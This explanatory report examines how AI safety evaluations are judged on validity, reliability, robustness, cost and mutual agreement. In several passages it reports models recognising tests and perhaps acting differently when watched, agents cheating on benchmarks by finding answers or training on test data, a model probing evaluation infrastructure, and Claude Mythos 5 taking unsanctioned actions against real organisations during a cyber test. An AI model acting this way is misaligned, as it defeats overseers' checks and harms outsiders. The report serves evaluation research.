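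Evaluators can measure part of a benchmark's validity by comparing it with other benchmarks, as researchers have begun to do for safety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). It would be a good sign if two honesty tests had a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with a general-knowledge test. If the figures were reversed, both honesty tests would probably be measuring mostly general knowledge. High agreement doesn't prove validity, because two tests can share a flaw, such as the same poor judge.

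Inferences from scores to broader claims are especially weak in safety evaluations. Toxicity scores mostly lack fixed reference points, such as the freezing point of water on a thermometer, so Yu and colleagues warn that a drop from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve the harm to users. Among other remedies, they suggest adjusting failure rates for how often real users make each kind of request.

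### When a model recognises the test

People use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in real use. Even a well-designed test can mislead them if the model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as a matter of ecological validity, which is how closely the test setting resembles the real one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

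Such a high figure matters because the overall failure rate can hide how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten of 1,000 test runs, and in 960 of the runs it considers whether it is being tested. If suspicion makes no difference, it fails about 1 per cent of the time with or without it. But if all ten failures happened in the 40 runs without suspicion, it fails in 25 per cent of those runs. An evaluator could report the two groups separately, but 40 runs is a small sample. A model may also suspect a test without writing so, and the runs without suspicion may differ in other ways, perhaps by being easier.

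The 96 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion changed what the model did, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, altered models' reasoning directly. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, covert behaviour increased when they suppressed reasoning about the model's situation and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test. But Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The two results may be compatible, since what a model writes about a test may not be what drives its choices.

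Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2's internals as well as in its written reasoning. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic published little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

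*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it thinks its actions there have no consequences. Something like this happened in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. Good behaviour by a suspicious model is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it.

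*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that a model's suspicion of being tested is harmless if it comes from the task itself and the tasks in the test and in real use are alike. A model with a chance to sabotage a power station might reasonably suspect a test, but it would suspect the same in a real power station. Evaluators should remove clues that appear only in tests, such as an obviously fake email address. A good result would be the same behaviour with and without suspicion, which matters more than a low rate of suspicion. Checking for this properly may require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

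### Reliability

Reliability is how little a score changes when someone repeats the measurement. Evaluators can run the same model again, reword the prompts or change the judge, and see how far the scores spread. Chance alone can produce surprisingly large differences. Suppose one chatbot fails five prompts out of 100 and another fails eight. If the prompts are a random sample, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

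√(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.035.

The standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points, more than the three-point gap between the chatbots. The evaluator would need about 540 prompts per chatbot for a three-point gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

Most benchmark papers skip this calculation. Only 16 per cent of those Bean and colleagues audited used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found that 94 per cent of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer, which doesn't help a buyer decide whether a three-point difference matters.

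Judges also add errors. In the benchmark on teenagers' mental health, an AI judge gave exactly the same label as an expert on 77 per cent of 30 sampled responses. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 90 per cent. Most disagreements arose where the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words. The judge would tend to miss the same implied meanings each time, so the scores could be very reliable but wrong, and running the test again would probably not expose the problem.

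Repeating somebody else's test requires knowing exactly what they did. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) addresses cases where two papers report different results for the same model on the same benchmark and readers can't tell why. Ghaderi scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed. The four papers on benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. The eight on benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, averaged 0.38, and none of them fully specified the software environment. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so the reliability of the scores is unknown.

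### Robustness

A suite is robust if its scores hold up under changed conditions or attempts to game them. Models can memorise questions that have been online, which is why von Laszewski and colleagues warn of drastic differences between benchmark results and real performance. Evaluators can test for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kind, keeping them private, and comparing scores on the two sets. If a model gets 95 per cent on the public questions and 80 per cent on the private ones, memorisation may explain the gap, or the private questions may simply be harder. A model trained before the public questions appeared can help distinguish between these explanations. If it gets 70 per cent on both sets, they are probably about equally hard.

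Agents can also cheat in ways other than memorization. Narayanan (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports that inspecting agents' logs revealed that some had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Solanke describes similar behaviour in PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can carry out the later stages of training a model. Some trained on the test data, and others downloaded an already-tuned model. The benchmark now includes an integrity check that affects which performance results count.

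The number of cheating cases found is usually a minimum. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and warns that the monitor may miss some. In one case, staff accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's infrastructure, which triggered a security alert but did no damage. A low count might result from an honest model, a well-protected test or a poor monitor. Planting known examples of cheating helps show how many the monitor catches.

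Cheating and memorisation also make a score less valid. If a comparison rates validity and robustness separately, the same leaked answers could lower a suite's rating on both. One sensible way to avoid this double counting is to judge validity on current evidence, and robustness on how well the suite would withstand publication, new models and people who want to beat it.

### Cost

The simplest cost is the price of running the test. In 2025 Narayanan reported 21,730 agent runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run. The price of a run can differ from that average depending on the setup. In November 2026 the company Runta compared 22 harnesses for coding agents (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* covers five models on 62 tasks with four attempts each, for a total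 of 27,280 runs. These runs used 83 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process), or about three million per run. Switching from the cheapest harness to the dearest, with the same model, multiplied the price of a task by between 1.8 and 5.0.

A price for testing one model means little without the harness and the number of attempts. Buyers may have trouble finding even a price, because none of the eight agent benchmark papers in Ghaderi's audit disclosed the cost of running the models in any form.

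People often cost more than computing. For part of its biological risk testing, Anthropic had participants work on research problems with Mythos 5.2 and graders assess their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's document on the model, which mentions two scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. If all the participants used the full time, they would spend 512 hours before any grading. At a hypothetical £100 an hour, those hours would cost £51,200, about five times the price of suite B.

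Another criterion is the work needed to build and maintain the suite. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, lists the work of writing tasks that reflect expertise in a field, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims. Solanke classed 137 of 195 code repositories as stale, which suggests that many designers stop maintaining their suites after publication. A stale repository may still work, but if it doesn't, whoever adopts the suite has to repair it.

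Finally, a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access and without some of its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate applies to one model in one unusually risky setup.

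Accidents can also happen when nobody means to give a model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. The company later screened roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as serious, but a search of that size adds to the cost of testing.

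Comparing suites by price leaves out harm to outsiders, because the evaluator doesn't pay for it. One could add the expected damage to the price, so that a 1 per cent chance of causing £500,000 of damage would add £5,000. Someone who thinks evaluators have no right to impose the risk on strangers would instead set a maximum level of risk and reject any suite that exceeded it, however cheap.

### Criteria that pull against each other

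Improving a suite on one criterion often makes it worse on another. If the designers publish their prompts and code, other teams can repeat the test and find mistakes, but developers can also train on the prompts, by accident or on purpose, and the scores gradually become less meaningful. Keeping everything private keeps the suite useful for longer, but as Ghosh notes, outsiders then find it harder to scrutinise or build on. A sensible compromise is for the designers to publish the method and some of the prompts and hold back the rest, which also lets them measure memorisation, though outsiders still have to trust them about the part they can't see.

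Realistic tests usually cost more and can be harder to repeat. A live website may change between runs, so scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Realism can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access and added real-time monitoring. By October it could resume most of its work. A sealed imitation of the internet would be safer and easier to reset, but it takes effort to build, and a model may find it easier to recognise.

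With a fixed budget, covering more risks also makes the estimate for each one less reliable. Suppose an evaluator can run 2,000 prompts and the model fails about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 prompts for each of 20 risks, the standard error for each risk is about 2.2 percentage points. With 400 prompts for each of five risks, it falls to about 1.1 points, but the evaluator learns nothing about the other 15. A regulator looking for any sign of trouble might prefer the first plan, and a developer checking whether a repair worked might prefer the second.

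Some suites can be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. Bean and colleagues note that a small, carefully sampled set of questions can be more valid than a large one and cost less to run. A more expensive suite therefore does not necessarily provide better evidence.

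## How far safety evaluations agree with each other

Suppose a company has to choose between two chatbots. The first gives fewer harmful answers on one safety suite, and the second gives fewer on another. The designers say both suites measure the same thing, yet the choice of suite determines which chatbot looks safer and so which one the company picks. A developer that had run both suites could also publish only the more favorable result.

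If one suite is simply stricter than another, every chatbot has a higher failure rate on it, but their order stays the same. The choice of suite matters most when the order changes, so researchers who study agreement mostly compare rankings.

### Changing the judge or the prompts

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five benchmarks that should agree, because all five draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which is the judge model together with its instructions, rubric and scale. They then tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four were ordinary chat models, three were "abliterated" (altered so that they rarely refuse), and six were popular variants with extra training, for instance in finance or medicine. Each model answered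 each prompt once and all five scorers judged the same answers, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from the model.

Safety scorers can disagree widely on the same benchmark. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97 per cent of answers unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45, 35, 29 and 12 per cent unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts any answer as unsafe, whereas the strictest of the others, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details.

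Changing the scorer moved the share of unsafe answers by a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points (the median across models), compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. A one-sided test gave p = 0.05, meaning that if scorers and prompts mattered equally, a result at least this favourable to scorers would turn up about one time in twenty. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive, which seems right for 13 models, some of which are variants of the same base model. Their design also can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of its rubric or scale.

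*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives partial support. In one analysis, the judge accounted for about as much of the variation in scores as the model being tested did (0.26 against 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with overlapping margins of error), but the model mattered more for ratings of concerning behaviour.

JailbreakBench's scorer was the most stable when the prompts changed, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold. Some of this stability may not reflect better scoring, because a scorer that rarely calls anything unsafe has little room to vary, and one that called everything safe would be perfectly stable.

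The rankings were more consistent at the top and bottom than in the middle. Gemma-2, one of the ordinary chat models, stayed among the three safest in every combination, and two abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. (These comparisons leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguishes between models.) The finance variant WiroAI-Finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, and two other variants, one medical and one financial, moved across six. Some of this movement is unavoidable because models with similar scores change places easily. A buyer could rely on almost any of these combinations to avoid the worst models, but not to choose between two middling ones.

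### Agreement by type of harm

Overall agreement can hide disagreement about particular harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore checked convergent and discriminant validity for each type of harm. They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For n models with no ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, D is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

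1. Pick a type of harm, such as privacy violations, and rank the models on each benchmark's privacy prompts.
2. Correlate the privacy rankings from each pair of benchmarks, and average the results. This is the convergent correlation.
3. Within each benchmark, correlate the privacy ranking with the rankings for every other harm, and average again. This is the discriminant correlation.
4. Compare the two. Privacy passes if the convergent correlation is higher.

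| Type of harm | Convergent | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

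Four of the ten types pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, a single correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the first seven rows are too close to the threshold to tell whether they pass. The last three are clearer. A benchmark's privacy ranking is much more similar to its own fraud or malware rankings than to another benchmark's privacy ranking.

The abliterated models probably raise most of these correlations, since a model that rarely refuses will rank as unsafe on nearly any harm. Even so, the correlations for privacy, politics and hate are low. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that scorers disagreed about most and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras could reveal private information. Some scorers penalised any real explanation, while others penalised only answers that gave usable steps. The comparison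 also matched categories by their labels, so "privacy" may cover different things in different benchmarks.

### Four benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails or web pages the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target. Four of the models show how much the results differed.

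| Model | AgentHarm, % unsafe | AgentDojo, % unsafe | InjecAgent, % unsafe | ODCV-Bench, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, and the safest on AgentDojo. To summarise the agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which measures how similar several rankings are. Add up each model's ranks across the m benchmarks. If every benchmark gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as they can be. If good ranks on one benchmark cancel bad ranks on another, the totals bunch together. W is the actual spread divided by the largest possible spread:

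W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean. W is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if every model has the same total.

The average W for m unrelated rankings is 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. This is because the rank totals have on average m times the variance of a single ranking when the rankings are unrelated, and m² times when they are identical. Li and colleagues got a W of 0.10, with p = 0.94, so unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94 per cent of the time.

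This result doesn't show that the benchmarks have nothing in common. By the usual approximation, four rankings of eleven models need a W of about 0.46 to reach p = 0.05, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks. If the true average were 0.2, the test would miss it more often than not. (There were eleven models because Llama 4 Maverick couldn't complete AgentHarm.)

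The data also contained less information than four full rankings would. Ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent and the other failed one case in 50, so that benchmark barely distinguished between them. The calculation excluded Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a high failure rate on InjecAgent. On AgentHarm, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is one response in 50. W also depends on how ties are treated. If tied models share their average rank and the formula corrects for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, still below 0.25.

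The AgentDojo results are also odd because three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, failed every AgentDojo case but no InjecAgent case, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues consider the vulnerability genuine because models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. But an error that affected every workplace alike, such as a reversed score, would leave those correlations unchanged. Such an error is only a possibility, but if AgentDojo's ranking of the models were reversed, W would rise to about 0.56 and p would fall to about 0.01, which most researchers would accept as evidence of agreement.

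### Whether an average would hold on other benchmarks

Averaging several benchmarks might cancel out their differences. Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how well this works. As *AI Cartography* (2026) explains, the generalisability coefficient G is the "true" variance divided by the variance one would expect to observe:

G = stable variance between models / (stable variance + error variance).

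The error includes each model's tendency to do unusually well on some benchmarks and badly on others. G is 0.25 if a quarter of the variance in average scores would persist on other benchmarks of the same kind.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered in four setups, from a direct question to one that splits a task into parts. The study found a G of 0.251 across 60,112 responses, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anything from worthless to very good.

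The estimate is so uncertain because it comes from only five models, since the sixth had no valid sycophancy results. It also changes a lot depending on which data are included. G is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0 with the data that Gringras excluded. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study for "near-zero" generalisability, but the October 2026 version supports only the weaker claim that the data are too limited to show whether generalisability is near zero. A rough projection puts G at 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight setups, so even three times as many benchmarks would leave about half the variance in the average as error.

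In a smaller experiment in the same study, five models answered 220 matched questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. On the 70 sycophancy questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 34 per cent in the multiple-choice format to 53 per cent in the open format, and the least sycophantic model changed from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. A simple program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

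### Safety scores that follow capability

Agreement between two benchmarks can also be misleading if both mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing* with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. They then correlated that score with results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

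| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

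For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675. A developer could therefore report safety progress on ETHICS and TruthfulQA just by training a larger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

These figures also explain some of the disagreement between suites. Researchers might use either TruthfulQA or the sycophancy test to measure honesty. If TruthfulQA has a correlation of 0.81 with capability and the sycophancy test has one of −0.67, the correlation between the two tests must be negative, between −0.98 and −0.11. A suite with only TruthfulQA would tend to favour more capable models, and one with only the sycophancy test would tend to favour weaker ones.

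A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice is better off if it repeats fewer myths, whatever the reason. The correlation matters more to a funder who wants to pay for improvements that wouldn't happen anyway. Capability probably explains less of the difference between closely matched models than it does across these 26, which ranged from very small to fairly large.

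The relationship may be different for agents. Li and colleagues list several benchmarks on which more capable models behaved worse, including one for shutdown resistance and similar behaviour. They also warn that an agent can look safe only because it isn't capable enough to do damage. They recommend comparing agents that are equally good at harmless tasks, which would help with both problems.

### Poor measures or several properties

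The two main possible explanations for this disagreement are that the suites measure safety poorly and that safety is several properties that don't rise and fall together. Random measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, including those between tests of the same property. But if safety is several properties, tests of the same one should agree strongly, and tests of two that conflict should give opposite rankings.

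The best evidence for several properties comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which compared 134 models on eight benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with those two. Random error can't easily produce negative correlations this strong. A single underlying factor explained 47 per cent of the variance between models, and three explained 77 per cent.

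Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The contextual harm factor is the least convincing, because it may reflect the scoring method and not a property of the models. It links AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, which tests how they handle health questions, and these are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text. The truthfulness factor is also strange, because it includes another test of refusing harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three factors, and that the names are only summaries.

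Even a single benchmark can measure more than one property. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Separate scores for direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text predicted hidden answers better than one overall score. The copyright score was the most distinct, correlating at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song lyric depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with refusing to help build a bomb. After they removed the copyright prompts, separate scores still predicted better than one score, but by a smaller margin.

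They also found good evidence for the other reading. HarmBench is one of four sets of harmful prompts in HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University. On the other three, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. These three tests can therefore do little to rank current models, whatever they measure.

Each reading is therefore right about some cases. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are separate properties, so better measurement would not make their rankings agree. The privacy results look more like a measurement problem, because the benchmarks use the same term but produce different rankings. The gap between 97 and 12 per cent on ForbiddenQuestions also looks like a measurement problem, although the scorers define "unsafe" somewhat differently. The agent results don't settle the matter, because the benchmarks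 differ in both the risks they test and how they score them.

A single average is risky on either reading, because the ranking can depend on how many tests of each kind are included. Suppose chatbot X refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 40 per cent of harmless ones, while Y refuses 85 per cent and answers 80 per cent. With one test of each kind, Y has the higher average, 82.5 to 67.5. With five tests of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, X has the higher average, 85.8 to 84.2. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this problem and lets the buyer decide how much unnecessary refusal is acceptable.

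Separate scores don't help if the judge is unreliable. Evaluators can check this without running the models again by giving the saved answers to a second judge with a different rubric. If two models swap ranks, the first judge's ranking is not a strong enough reason to choose between them.

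## Turning expert judgments into scores

Running a benchmark on a few models leaves some of its qualities unmeasured. How long it will stay useful, for example, depends on what developers do after its release. People who compare benchmarks therefore ask experts to judge such qualities, then convert the judgments into numbers. Funders do the same for research areas, where there is often nothing to run.

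### Points for removing risk

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), McGregor, Lu and colleagues present BenchRisk, a system that scores benchmarks. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relied on it. They also listed 196 mitigations, practices that make a failure less likely or less damaging. For example, one failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, and one mitigation is for its owners to restrict on-demand testing.

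The failure modes fall under five dimensions of what McGregor and colleagues call "reliability", a term they use to mean much more than getting the same score twice. Correctness is mainly about bias, consistency about random variation, and comprehensiveness about coverage. Intelligibility is whether users understand the results, and longevity is whether the benchmark keeps its value over time.

A benchmark's score on one dimension takes five steps.

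1. Experts give each failure mode a severity from 0 to 1. Anything below 0.25 is a minor loss of quality, and the top band, from 0.75, is for failures that could make the benchmark useless at once.
2. Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, as if it were certain to happen.
3. Each mitigation that the benchmark has adopted cuts the likelihood, the severity or both by a fraction that experts have also chosen.
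4. Severity times likelihood gives the risk that remains.
5. The benchmark earns the difference between the original risk and the remaining risk. The points are added up and rescaled, so that 100 means it has dealt with every known risk.

Unlimited testing has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, restricts testing on demand, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7. It therefore earns

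0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points.

WinoGrande, a public test of language understanding, has no such restriction and gets no points. If AILuminate adopted a second mitigation that halved the likelihood again, it would gain only another 0.12 points, although the same mitigation would add 0.4 points to a benchmark that had no mitigations.

Because every likelihood starts at 1, the scores don't reflect how often failures happen. A rare failure counts as much as a common one if experts think they are equally severe. Points for minor failures can also offset a catastrophic one. Removing five failures with a severity of 0.2 each adds as much to the score as removing one with a severity of 1, so a benchmark could score well by removing minor failures and still have a fatal flaw.

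### Why most benchmarks age badly

The published scores show the same weakness almost everywhere. The last row of the table averages all 26 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
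| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| All 26 | 12 | 46 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 40 |

Of the 26 benchmarks, 21 score lowest on longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute this more to the designers' aims than to carelessness, since academics have strong reasons to publish their data so that others can repeat the work. The two exceptions, AILuminate and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, keep important material secret. A low longevity score is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to use a benchmark for years, but it may not matter to a researcher who wants to find out this month where a model goes wrong.

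It is less clear whether the longevity score predicts how long a benchmark lasts. Models improved most slowly on ARC-AGI-Private, but McGregor and colleagues could compare only seven benchmarks, which they say is far too few to draw conclusions. The list of failure modes also omitted a problem with ARC-AGI-Private. Entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions, and the benchmark's designers suspect this was enough to let entrants tune their systems to the hidden questions. The BenchRisk team has since proposed a new failure mode for this problem. Even a score of 100 would mean only that a benchmark had dealt with the failures people had already identified.

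Three of the scored benchmarks share an author with BenchRisk: AILuminate, which ranked first; the bias test BBQ; and version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark. Version 0.5 ranked only twelfth, so a shared author didn't guarantee a good score. But AILuminate had an advantage even if everyone involved was honest. BenchRisk began as a list of problems with version 0.5 and their fixes. AILuminate is the next version, and its builders set out to solve those problems, so it could be expected to score well.

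The other advantage is inside knowledge. For the three benchmarks with a shared author, each benchmark's authors entered the scores and the BenchRisk team confirmed them. The team scored the rest from public documents, and expects those scores to be too low because some good practices never get written down. The team also acknowledges that the order of scoring matters, although it could help or hurt early benchmarks. AILuminate leads by 13 points and may well deserve first place, but the size of the lead is hard to interpret.

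### How far the raters agreed

To see how much the scores depend on who assigns them, five of the BenchRisk authors separately judged which of the 196 mitigations BBQ had adopted. All five agreed on 117. They split four to one on 33 and three to two on 46. On average, two raters agreed on about 79 per cent of the mitigations.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

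κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

McGregor and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53, which is moderate by the usual convention. With observed agreement of 79.2 per cent, this implies a chance agreement of about 56 per cent, since (0.792 − 0.557)/(1 − 0.557) ≈ 0.53. Most of the disagreements came from slips or from subjective questions. The published scores should be somewhat more reliable than this, because two reviewers discussed each one until they agreed, which helps catch slips.

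But the five raters only judged whether BBQ had adopted each practice. They didn't set the severities or the fractions again, so the kappa doesn't show whether other experts would have chosen 0.8 and 0.7. If those experts had decided that restricting tests cuts the likelihood by half, AILuminate would have earned 0.4 points for it instead of 0.56. The check also covered only one benchmark, and all five raters had helped to develop the system.

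### A rubric with the opposite view of secrecy

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier rubric that rewards different qualities. Its 46 criteria cover a benchmark's life cycle and come from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers.

- Design: for example, whether the designers define what they are testing, involve experts in the field and report how well humans do.
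- Implementation: whether the code and data are available, and whether a script reproduces the original results.
- Documentation: whether the designers explain how they built the benchmark and what its limitations are.
- Maintenance: whether anyone has checked the code in the past year and users can report problems.

Reuel and colleagues give a benchmark 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for acknowledging the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. They argue that this scale shows differences more clearly than 0, 1, 2 and 3 would, but multiplying every score by five can't change any ranking. The equal steps between scores matter more, because they give a benchmark a third of full marks for acknowledging a problem without addressing it.

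At least two authors reviewed each of 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen had no easy script for reproducing the published results. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0.

All criteria within each score have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much towards a benchmark's usability as reporting statistical uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues concede that designers could game this by meeting the easy criteria first, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. This is a good defence of a checklist but a weaker one of a ranking, because a benchmark that met ten easy criteria would rank above one that met nine hard ones.

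McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two rubrics' scores. One reason is that BetterBench gives points for making test data accessible, while BenchRisk gives points for keeping them away from developers. BetterBench also focuses mostly on whether researchers can understand, run and repeat a test. BenchRisk scores a test on the assumption that some developers will try to beat it, some users won't read the documentation, and somebody may rely on the result for a decision about safety. For example, GPQA scores twice as high as MMLU on BetterBench but only three points higher on BenchRisk (43 to 40).

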